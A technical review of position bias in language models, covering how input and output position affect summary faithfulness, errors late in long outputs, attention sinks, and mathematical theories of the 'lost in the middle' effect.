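No study seems to have repeated Wan and colleagues' measurement on the strongest models of 2026. The models in their position curves and in the studies by Ravaut and colleagues and by Buchmann and colleagues all date from 2024 or earlier.

The nearest recent test, by Ma, found no significant effect of article order on the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash's overviews. The scoring makes that null result even less informative than it first appears. SummaC could process only 512 tokens at a time, so Ma cut each article into chunks, compared the summary with every chunk and averaged the scores. As in the example of five documents and five sentences, averaging gives a low score to a statement that one chunk fully supports, because the other chunks are about something else. Ma acknowledges that the scores were low and varied little with position.

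In Huang and colleagues' tests of open models, article order also made little difference to two word-overlap scores, which measure how much the wording of a summary matches another text. A summary that changed "3 May" to "5 May" would score almost the same, so these scores cannot show whether the model reported the first article more accurately than the third.

A proper replication would not cost much. Wan and colleagues report spending about $229 in total on GPT-4o, for both writing and judging summaries. It would be harder to find a judge that is reliable on summaries by current models. These contain fewer and subtler errors than the labelled summaries from BART and PEGASUS, and to check a judge on them, people would have to read long sources closely enough to catch the errors themselves.

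## Errors near the end of a long output

Models often make more mistakes near the end of a long output than near its beginning. When a summary follows the order of its source, this could partly explain why models appear to summarize the start of the input more accurately.

### Scoring a summary in five parts

The most detailed evidence on summaries comes from Yang, Yoon and colleagues (May 2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*. They asked four small models to summarize sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in about 30% of the original length. They then cut each summary into five equal parts and had a model split the sentences into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be right or wrong on their own. A second model scored each fact against each piece of the source, and they kept the fact's highest score, much as in Wan and colleagues' measure.

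The drop at the end is the mean score of the first four parts minus the score of the last. For Llama-3.1-8B with 8,000-token sources, the five scores were 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67. The first four average 0.76, so the drop is 0.09.

In the paper's main text, Llama's score falls more steeply at this length, from 0.76 to 0.61. But an appendix table lists the same figures, and the main text's figures for the seven other source lengths, under GPT-4o mini. The Llama scores used here appear in two appendix tables, so the table in the main text is probably mislabelled.

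The next table averages the scores for long summaries over all eight source lengths, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and source | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Wikipedia | 74.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia | 80.6 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Wikipedia | 80.5 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
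| Llama-3.1-8B, Wikipedia | 72.9 | 75.9 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 65.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arXiv papers | 76.3 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 73.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMed papers | 79.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, government reports | 82.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 5.4 |

Only GPT-4o mini's scores fell from each fifth of the output to the next. Llama's scores on Wikipedia were roughly level until they fell in the last fifth, and on all four kinds of source it scored lower in the first fifth than in the second. Mistral's scores did not decline steadily and were lowest in the first fifth.

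Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as summaries get longer, but their scores support this for only two of the four models. When they asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words, the average drop was 9.7 points for GPT-4o mini, 6.6 for Llama, 5.3 for Qwen and 4.8 for Mistral. In long summaries, the drop was larger for Llama and Qwen but smaller for GPT-4o mini and Mistral. Mistral is therefore an exception only in long summaries.

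The long summaries were also shorter than requested. For 7,000-token sources, the researchers asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words, and the four models averaged 751 to 925. The researchers excluded summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which was common with long sources, so the scores leave out the worst long outputs.

A drop in consistency scores near the end of both 150-word and 900-word summaries may have more to do with how summaries end than with how long they are. Many end with a general remark, such as "Overall, the town's fortunes have followed the price of coal." No single passage supports such a remark, so it will probably score low even if it fairly describes the whole source. Some of the drop could therefore come from how consistency is scored.

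Scoring each fact separately also avoids a bias that can arise when a judge reads the whole summary. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), GPT-4o was less accurate at detecting errors in the middle of long responses than at the beginning or end. A judge with the same weakness would miss more errors in the middle of a summary, so the middle would seem more accurate than it was.

### Two tests of the cause

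One possible cause is that summaries put the plainest facts first and leave minor or awkward details for the end. If so, summaries by people should show the same drop. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's and journalists' summaries of CNN/DM articles, choosing examples with long summaries and sources of about 2,000 tokens. Llama's scores fell below 0.6 in the final part. The journalists' scores dipped around the middle and then recovered.

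This is evidence that a summary doesn't have to get less faithful towards its end, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the model's summaries, because the journalists chose different facts and wrote in a different style. CNN/DM summaries are lists of highlights, which rarely need a closing remark.

The other test measured attention, because as a model writes, it might rely more on its own earlier sentences than on the source. The researchers divided the source and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention weights between each block and the summary's first, middle and last sentences. For Llama, the weights were nearly four times as high for the last sentence as for the other two. For Mistral, which had no steady decline, they were about the same for all three. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that errors increase when a model pays more attention to its own earlier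 text.

This correlation may suggest a cause but can't establish one, and it rests mainly on a contrast between two models that differ in many other ways. Some shift of attention is unavoidable, because later sentences in a summary have more earlier summary text to attend to. A closing remark that sums up the summary would draw on that text, and the scoring method also penalises such remarks. Attention to the summary could therefore rise as scores fall without one causing the other.

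A better test would reduce the model's attention to its own text while it writes the last sentences, then check whether the errors decrease. Yang and colleagues compared four remedies. The most successful summarised chunks separately and merged the results, but that changes much more than attention.

### Lists that get worse further down

Bullet-point summaries make it easy to see where errors fall. In *From Single to Multi* (2024, published in 2025), Belem, Maekawa and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B to list all the information on a given subtopic in 2 to 10 news articles or conversations. GPT-4o mini then checked each bullet against a reference list of the points known to be in the documents.

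Bullets further down the list were less accurate for all five models, regardless of the number of documents, except that accuracy rose over the first three positions. When the researchers read the summaries, they found that models often opened with broad introductory statements that matched no specific point. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to end with one or two "takeaway" bullets.

In this study, an error is any bullet that matches nothing on the reference list, a much broader category than unfaithful statements. The researchers read more than 700 bullets from summaries of two documents and sorted the errors by type. In the news summaries, fabrications made up 0% to 9% of errors, depending on the model, and misrepresented details made up 9% to 37%. Most errors were too general, off the subtopic or redundant.

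The decline down the list may therefore reflect relevance more than faithfulness. A set of ten conversations contained about six relevant points on average. Once a model has listed those, any further bullet can only repeat one of them or count as an error, even if the documents fully support it. A model that lists its most relevant points first would produce the same decline without misreporting anything.

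Belem and colleagues also tried to trace errors to the input documents. They counted a document as the origin of an erroneous bullet if the two shared a run of 50 characters. In three of the five models, errors came slightly more often from documents near the end of the input. This method can trace only errors copied nearly word for word. The result also does not show that the models handled later documents less accurately, because a model that used those documents more would take more errors from them even if its accuracy were the same for every document.

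### Errors that lead to more errors

Early errors may also cause later ones. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six tasks that each have only one correct long answer. One task was to write the complement of a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G. Models were less accurate later in their answers. When 15% of the items written so far were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time.

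Finding early and late errors in the same answer doesn't alone show that errors spread, since a difficult problem produces both. The researchers therefore edited the models' own DNA answers partway through, either making correct letters wrong or correcting wrong ones, and had the models write the next letter again. Introducing errors lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. The correctness of the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten letters.

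Even with the correctness of the earlier letters held constant, the chance of a correct letter fell by 0.43 as the answer grew, and 95% of that fall came within the first 67 letters. If summaries behaved the same way, most of the effect of length itself would come early, and a long output would keep getting worse mainly because of the errors it already contained.

The DNA results call for caution for two reasons. First, Amit and colleagues compared answers with the correct sequence position by position, so a model that skipped one letter would be marked wrong on nearly everything after it, even if it swapped every remaining letter correctly. They report that realigning the sequences changed the results on some tasks. Second, each letter of the answer comes from the letter at the same position in the source, so a model that lost its place in the input would look like one that got worse as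 it wrote.

The same confound appears in a test where models answered from memory, without any source text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for five facts about a topic in a single request. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The fifth fact was last in both the request and the answer, so either position could have caused the drop, and the later questions may also have been harder.

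Correct answers also came in runs. Accuracy was 57% after four correct answers in a row, against a baseline of 30%, and it fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treat this as momentum within an answer. But half their topics were among Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half among its least viewed, and a model that knows a topic well will get several facts right in a row even without momentum. Editing the earlier answers, as Amit and colleagues did, would show how much they affect the later ones.

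*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in hallucinations towards the end of generated answers. Many of those answers were short, with 12 claims or fewer.

### When the summary follows the order of the source

Suppose the position of information in a source has no effect on how faithfully a model reports it, but 90% of the model's claims are faithful in the first half of a summary and 80% in the second. If the summary follows the source's order exactly, claims about the first half of the source will be 90% faithful and claims about the second half 80%. A plot of faithfulness by source position would then show a 10-point advantage for the start of the source, even though the difference comes from position in the summary.

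The looser the match between the two orders, the smaller this false advantage. If 60% of the claims about each half of the source appear in the matching half of the summary, the figures become 86% and 84%:

first half of source: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86

second half of source: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80 = 84

How closely models follow the source order depends on the task. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) studied 250-word answers that people and models wrote from 20 ranked documents. The correlation between a cited document's rank in the input and its place in the answer averaged 0.39 for people and 0.29 for models. The model average is close to the 60% case above, so in answers like these the false advantage would be about a fifth of the real drop across the output.

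Summaries of a single continuous document probably follow the order of their source more closely, because order matters in a narrative or an argument. *Induction of Word and Phrase Alignments for Automatic Document Summarization* (2009) matched the words in summaries to those in their source documents. A summary's next phrase usually continued from where the previous one left off in the document, although backward jumps were also common.

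Wan and colleagues plotted scores by source position without accounting for where each sentence appeared in the summary. If summaries follow the source order, worse performance late in the output could explain part of the advantage for the start of the input on Multi-XScience. It could not explain the recovery at the end of their U-shaped curves, because it would lower the scores for late documents. If the summaries behind those curves also followed the source order, the end of the input had a larger advantage than the curves show.

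Reordering the input does not separate the effects of input and output position if the model follows the order it is given, because moving an article from last to first in the input also moves it from last to first in the summary. Ma's test with three news articles in all six input orders has this limitation, because the model could choose the order in which it reported them.

An apparent effect of output position may also come from source position. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the last fifth of a summary may have scored poorly because it reported the last pages of the source, which the model may have handled less well regardless of how much it had already written. Image descriptions offer a partial check, because a picture has no first or last page. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that three models that read images and text mentioned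 non-existent objects more often later in their descriptions of 500 photographs. However, models may describe the most obvious objects first, so the later ones may be harder to identify.

### Separating the two positions

To separate the effects of input position and output position, an experiment has to vary the two orders independently. The experimenter puts two articles of similar length in the prompt in both possible orders. For each order, the model writes two summaries with one paragraph per article, one covering the first article first and the other covering it last. The experimenter then checks each paragraph only against its own article. Each article appears in all four combinations of input and output position, so differences in difficulty between articles cancel out.

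With invented results, the percentage of faithful claims might look like this:

| | Reported first | Reported last |
|---|---|---|
| Article first in the input | 92 | 84 |
| Article last in the input | 90 | 82 |

The score is 2 points higher for the start of the input in either column, and 8 points higher for the start of the output in either row. An ordinary summary that follows the order of its source would supply only the top-left and bottom-right figures, 92 and 82, which would make the advantage of the start of the input look like 10 points.

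Asking a model to report the articles in reverse order might itself make the task harder, which would lower the other two figures, 84 and 90. Each row and each column contains one of these figures, so the averages would still give the right difference for both positions.

No study seems to have used this design on text summaries by early December 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026), which had five models list the data points in images of scatter plots. It swapped the writing order, so that the same points came early in one version and late in the other. On 100 charts with a single series of points, the swap moved content from about 12% to about 85% of the way through the output. Precision, the share of listed points that are correct, was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower in every model when the same content came late.

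On 200 other charts, the swap moved content only from about 40% to 60% of the way through, and the effect was smaller for some models. The effect ranged from 3.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.0 for Qwen3.8 Flash and was statistically significant for four of the five models. Points on the right side of the chart were also less precise in three models, by 3.0 to 7.4 points, but writing order had a larger effect than position in the picture in every model except Claude Haiku 4.5.

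These results show that output position alone can lower accuracy, including in models from 2026. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to summaries. Precision fell by 1.0 to 2.8 points for every 100 data points written, and a 900-word summary contains far fewer separate claims than a dense chart has points. A list of coordinates also gives a model few cues for keeping its place, whereas a paragraph about one article names the article's people and events.

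## Why early and late text get more weight than the middle

Researchers have proposed several reasons why language models often give more weight to the start and end of their input than to the middle. The left-to-right attention rule and the attention sink could explain the advantage for the start. Residual connections and position signals could explain the advantage for the end, and training can strengthen or weaken both advantages. Almost all of this work concerns how strongly each part of the input influences the model's next token. There is much less evidence on whether the model then reports that part accurately.

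### The left-to-right rule

A token can attend only to itself and to the tokens before it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this rule shifts influence towards the start of the input, and that the shift grows with the number of layers.

A calculation with three tokens shows how. Suppose each token gives equal weight to itself and to every token before it. After one layer, token 3 is an equal mixture, with a third from each token. In the second layer it again takes a third of each vector, but two of those vectors are now mixtures themselves. Token 1 still contains only token 1, token 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, and token 3 is a third of each. The new shares are:

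token 1: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

token 2: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18

token 3: 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18

Token 1's share rises from 33% to 61%, although neither layer gave it more attention than the other tokens. Its share grows because token 2 already contains some of token 1. It reaches 79% after three layers and 89% after four.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extended this calculation to inputs of any length. By that formula, the first tenth of a very long text supplies 10% of the last token's mixture after one layer, 33% after two, 60% after three and 80% after four. The extra weight therefore falls on the opening of a document as well as its first token, though each added layer concentrates it in a smaller part of the opening.

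Wu and colleagues proved a more general result that allows unequal weights. As long as the learned numbers behind the weights stay within fixed bounds, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. The proof works because the step that turns scores into weights never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero, so some influence from the first token reaches every later token in every layer. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the drift toward the first token but does not stop it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that a sequence of words has no position bias of its own, so the rule itself creates the asymmetry.

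Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on a matching task. The input was eight items, each followed by a label, and then a ninth item of the same kind as one of the eight. The network had to give the label of the matching item. During training the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight places, so nothing in the data favoured the start. The networks still gave more weight to earlier items, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

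The theorem describes an attention-only network. Real models don't collapse onto their first token, and Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. The rule also can't explain why models differ. Nearly all the models in the position tests work from left to right, yet some do best with a fact at the end and others do equally well wherever it appears.

### Attention sinks

The attention weights a token gives to other tokens must add up to one, even when none of those tokens is useful. Models tend to put the spare weight on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named this pattern the attention sink. In all but the two lowest layers, the last token of a 4,096-token input often gave more than half of its attention to the first.

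Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of attention goes to the first token for a typical prompt in Llama 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They argue that this concentration, called an attention sink, is useful. Every layer of attention mixes the tokens' vectors, and after many layers the vectors could become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. An attention head, one of the parallel comparisons within a layer, can avoid adding to this mixing by attending to a token whose vector contributes almost nothing.

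One attention head in Google's Gemma 7B attended sharply to an apostrophe when that was the previous token. Otherwise, it attended to the marker at the start of the input, which contributed least to the head's output. When researchers changed a single word in an input, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors without the start marker than with it.

This account makes attention sinks weaker evidence for primacy than is commonly assumed. The first token is usually a meaningless marker that the software adds to every input. A model can attend heavily to this marker without attending to the first paragraph of a contract, so a large sink does not by itself show that the model uses a document's opening well.

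Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, examined the link between attention sinks and a preference for one end of the input in four tiny models of about a million parameters each. The size of the sink and the preference changed independently. Changing only the training objective, with the same architecture, removed almost all of the sink.

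Models this small may not be a good guide to large ones. Rizwan and colleagues describe earlier work in which a different team added a gate that lets a head output nothing. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, but it had no such effect in the tiny models. The large model also scored 58.8 with the gate on long-context tests at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 without it. Removing the sink may help with long inputs, but that score does not show which positions benefited.

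Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, combines such gates with layers that keep a fixed-size record of the input instead of attending to every token. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Moonshot's report on the model gives benchmark scores but no measurements of its attention sinks.

### Residual connections and position signals

A residual connection adds the result of attention to the vector a token already has, so the vector keeps some of the token's own information from layer to layer. This favours the last token, because the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector.

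The table repeats the three-token calculation with and without a residual connection. With the connection, each new vector is half the old vector and half the equal mixture. The figures show what percentage of token 3's final vector comes from each token.

| Layers | Attention only: token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | With residual: token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 17 | 17 | 67 |
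| 2 | 61 | 28 | 11 | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| 3 | 79 | 18 | 4 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 | 89 | 10 | 1 | 56 | 24 | 20 |

With the residual connection, the early and late tokens have larger shares of the weight than the middle ones after two and three layers. By the fourth layer, the last token has the smallest share, so a fixed half-and-half split between the residual connection and attention only delays the drift of weight towards the start of the text.

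In the example, only the last token gains from this kind of recency. In Chowdhury's formula for longer inputs, influence falls from the first token to the second-last and then jumps at the last. A document at the end of a prompt usually doesn't contain the last token, because a question and some markers follow it. Residual connections alone therefore can't explain why models often do well with a fact in the last document.

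Position signals give more weight to nearby text, which late in a long answer includes the model's own earlier output. Some models subtract a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Others, including Llama 3 and Qwen, use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are.

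Wu and colleagues calculated how the distance penalty counteracts the left-to-right rule. The most influential token is about t/(eᵐ − 1) places back, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the penalty. With m = 0.5, that is about 15 tokens back in a 10-layer model and 62 in a 40-layer model. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end, and more layers move it towards the start. In a long input, influence has a single peak and falls on both sides of it, so these two effects alone don't produce the U-shaped "lost in the middle" curve.

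RoPE's bias towards recent text is much weaker. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues found that a token's weight falls roughly as e^(−c(d/10,000)²), where d is the distance in tokens and c is a constant. If c is 1, a token 1,000 places back loses about 1% of its weight and one 10,000 places back loses about 63%. Some newer models rotate their vectors far more slowly than the formula assumes, which would weaken the effect further.

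### Training

In Wu and colleagues' matching task, a U-shaped curve appeared only when the matching item was always either first or last during training. After this training, networks with a position signal did better at both ends than in the middle, but networks without one learned to prefer only the first item. No U-shape appeared when the training data had no position bias or a different kind.

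Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, propose that models acquire the U-shape by adapting to two demands in their training text. Predicting the next word sometimes requires information from anywhere earlier in the text and sometimes requires only the last few words. They tested this by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven items.

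Models trained to repeat the whole list recalled nearly everything and tended to begin with the first item, so their primacy was mostly in output order rather than accuracy. Models trained on the last few items did better with items closer to the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model trained on both still recalled almost everything, but it began its lists from either end.

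Two further experiments link primacy in these models to the left-to-right rule and to attention sinks. A recurrent network, an older design that also works from left to right, showed strong primacy when trained to repeat the whole list. T5, which can attend to its input in both directions, showed none. T5 also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that primacy needs both left-to-right processing and a task that covers the whole input.

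To test the role of the sinks, the researchers disrupted the layers in which the first token received the most attention. On the whole-list task, recall fell across the list, most of all for the first item. On the last-items task, it did not change significantly. Disrupting attention to other positions reduced recall only locally. This is better evidence that sinks matter for recall than their size alone, and it suggests that they support recall across the whole list rather than simply favouring its opening.

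Lists of 64 nouns are very different from ordinary training text, and Salvatore and colleagues did not measure how often real text requires information from each distance. Their results show that such requirements can produce a U-shape, but not that they cause the one in commercial models.

Training can also reduce the disadvantage of the middle. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter model, on another 200 billion tokens to extend its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Three quarters of the added text came from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. They planted a sentence at various depths and measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability.

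In inputs of 16,000 tokens or more, perplexity was at first particularly high when the sentence was 30% to 80% of the way through, but it fell substantially there as training continued. The usual pass-or-fail score reached 100% after 50 billion training tokens, while perplexity kept improving until about 150 billion. A model may therefore still have weaker access to some positions even when its accuracy curve is flat at 100%.

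The researchers also counted retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy tokens from the input to the output. Training increased their number and made them more effective, but the strongest ones mostly stayed the same. Of the top 30 heads, 24 stayed in the top 30 over the first 20 billion tokens, and 28 or 29 did at each later stage. Long-context training seems to have strengthened mechanisms that the model already had. The study didn't include a comparison run trained only on short documents, so it can't show that the long documents caused these changes.

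A smaller amount of training can also redirect attention. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a new method of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The model placed 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context after ordinary fine-tuning, and 41.4% after the new method. More attention to the content doesn't guarantee that the model will report it correctly.

### The theories of 2026

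Four theories published in 2026 try to derive the U-shape mathematically, and each depends on different assumptions.

Chowdhury argues that the U-shape exists before any training. In a model with random weights, no token matches another better than chance, so each token gives roughly equal weight to all the tokens before it, as in the three-token example. The theory adds residual connections and leaves out the parts of the network that process each token separately. Chowdhury compared it with an untrained 24-layer version of Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B on inputs of 2,048 tokens, measuring how much the last token's vector changes when the input at a given position changes slightly. This influence was high at the start, low in the middle and very high at the last token. The predicted and measured rankings of the positions had a correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because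 a randomly chosen direction is still random after a rotation.

Chowdhury then compared the network before and after ordinary training. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times after. Training also spread the spike at the last token over the final 10% to 15% of the input, which could help a document near the end. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model also showed spikes of influence at the boundaries between them. Chowdhury concludes that each segment has its own small U-shape.

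The untrained model's U-shape is in influence rather than accuracy, since an untrained model can't answer questions, and Chowdhury does not claim that influence directly measures retrieval. Chowdhury argues that ordinary training has difficulty correcting the middle's low influence, because positions with little influence receive weak learning signals. The much flatter lookup curves of large recent models suggest that enough training can largely overcome this, at least on easy questions.

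Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, address the problem Wu and colleagues left open. In their theory, the left-to-right rule biases the model towards the start of the text, while residual connections and position signals bias it towards the end. The theory assumes that, on average, the attention of later tokens is never centred further back than that of earlier ones. In the models they tested, exceptions were rare and tiny.

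The theory also allows the balance between the old vector and the attention result to vary by layer. Influence collapses onto the first token if the total weight on attention, added up over all layers, grows without limit as a model gets deeper, but not if the total stays finite. A fixed half-and-half split, as in the table, makes the total grow without limit, so it always leads to collapse eventually.

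To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured that balance in each layer of ten trained models and predicted how influence would be distributed over the input. They measured each prediction's error as the average distance influence would have to move to match the measured distribution, as a share of the input's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half split and 0.09 for their version. They also rescaled the attention part of six models, and in all 24 comparisons the theory correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would rise or fall.

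Chowdhury objects that a theory using values from trained models can't separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. The objection is fair about the origin of the U-shape, but it doesn't undermine the predictions, because the researchers estimated the balance without using the influence measurements they were trying to predict. Most of the tests used inputs of only 256 tokens, and some used 2,048. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and failed retrieval for future work.

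Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, come closest to deriving accuracy itself, but for a much simpler system. Each token is a point on a circle that interacts with the points before it, and a distance penalty gives nearer points more weight. The model "retrieves" an earlier token if the last point finishes close to where that token began. They prove that the chance of retrieval is U-shaped across token positions, with a single lowest point, if the tokens are random and independent, the distance penalty is above zero and the network is not too deep. The distance penalty gives tokens near the end an advantage that rises gradually, so it could help a whole passage there and not only the last token.

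Their system has no trained weights, and its predicted accuracy is close to guessing at every position. The predicted difference between positions is inversely proportional to the length of the input, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, one model's loss in the middle of worked maths solutions grew steeply with length. The theorem explains how a U-shape can arise, but not the size of the effects in real models.

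Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, treat a model's layers as steps in a continuous process and calculate how sensitive the output is to each position. Causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, can amplify the influence of early text, and residual connections can preserve the influence of late text. They conclude, more cautiously than the other papers, that neither forces a U-shape, in which both ends have more influence than the middle, for all weights and all tasks. A U-shape follows if the two ends contribute enough, the middle contributes little enough, and the contributions don't cancel out. In simulations, each of their methods for evening out influence worked on the quantity it targeted, but some did not reliably reduce the middle's disadvantage.

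Huan and Yuan's conclusion fits the test results best. If architecture alone determined the curve, models with the same basic design would favour the same end, but in the lookup tests the favoured end differed even between two seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. Architecture probably makes a U-shape likely, and training and the task then determine how much of it shows up in accuracy.

### Measurements inside the layers

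In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) estimated how much the vector at each position, in each layer, affects a model's prediction of the next word. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so that every word appeared at every position in the window and differences between words cancelled out.

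In the early layers, the last fifth of the window accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total contribution. That share grew with depth, until in the final layer almost all of it came from the last word. Primacy was weaker, peaking in the early layers and then settling at a lower level. The pattern barely changed when the researchers scrambled the words, so it does not depend on the meaning of the text. Content words such as nouns and verbs showed more primacy than function words such as "the" and "of". The dip in the middle was clearer with windows of 50 words.

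Fading primacy is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that the start gains influence with depth, because the two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues calculate how much of the original first token reaches the last token's vector. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh measure how much the vector at each position matters in each layer, and by the later layers the last word's vector already contains information from earlier words. Some of the rise in recency is also built into their measure, because the model predicts from the last vector alone.

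*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yi and colleagues that the shallow layers, the first ones the input passes through, are critical in determining which positions receive attention. That agrees with the early peak in primacy. But ten or even 50 words is a very short input, and predicting the next word depends heavily on the word just before it, so these measurements can't show how a model treats text deep inside a long document, such as page forty of a contract.

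### From weak access to a wrong statement

These accounts all concern access, meaning how well information from a given position reaches the model's output. Weak access leads to an unfaithful output only if the model also fills the gap with something the source doesn't support. A model with poor access to the date in the Ellsby museum notice could leave the date out and stay faithful.

How much this matters depends on how often the model fills gaps. Let a be the chance that the model has usable access to a fact, and f the chance that it states something anyway when it does not. If everything it states without access is wrong, then:

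share of statements that are faithful = a / (a + (1 − a) × f)

The table applies this to invented figures in which access is 95% at the start of the input and 80% in the middle.

| | Start | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Usable access | 95% | 80% |
| Faithful statements if the model fills 10% of gaps | 99.5% | 97.6% |
| Faithful statements if the model fills 90% of gaps | 95.5% | 81.6% |

The same 15-point difference in access changes faithfulness by about 2 points in one case and 14 in the other. If the model fills few gaps, position would mostly affect what a summary covers.

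Several results on summaries and cited answers suggest that models often leave out content. When the key content came later in the source, Ravaut and colleagues found that coverage fell but consistency did not, and Buchmann and colleagues found that answers got worse with no clear change in the quality of the cited evidence. The recall experiments of Salvatore and colleagues also measured omission, since their accuracy curves counted how many listed items the model repeated, not how many it made up.

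The clearest support for gap-filling comes from a task that requires an answer. When Zhang and colleagues placed a maths problem in the middle of similar ones, the older models often gave the answer to a different problem instead of declining to answer. In the 2023 lookup experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell below its score with no documents, which also suggests gap-filling.

Attention sinks suggest how this could happen. A head that finds no match attends to the start marker and contributes almost nothing, but the model still has to produce a next token. Other text in the input and patterns learned in training then have more influence on that token. The model could write "the notice gives no date", but only if that phrase is more probable than a plausible date. This is an inference from how sinks work, and Barbero and colleagues did not test it.

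The form of the request therefore probably matters as much as the position of the fact. A summary of the Ellsby notice can omit the opening date without seeming incomplete, but a form with a field for the date requires an answer, and a model with weak access to the date is more likely to supply a wrong one. So position effects should harm faithfulness more in question answering and data extraction than in open-ended summaries, where they would mainly reduce coverage.

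## Reordering and prompting within one call

If a model uses the middle of its input less reliably than the rest, a developer can keep the source whole and move the important text to a position the model uses better, tell the model where to look, or repeat the question closer to the text that answers it. Each method adds little overhead, and reordering and repetition have raised accuracy on some question sets. There is much weaker evidence that any of them makes summaries more faithful.

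### Ordering documents by relevance

Search systems usually give each document a relevance score, so software can sort the documents before the model receives them. It can put the most relevant documents first, last, or at both ends with the least relevant in the middle.

In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared these orders with their own method, AttnRank, on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Ten open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters received five documents per question. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. In the second column, A is the most relevant document and E the least.

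| Order | Example | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Most relevant first | A B C D E | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Most relevant last | E D C B A | 43.55 | 34.50 |
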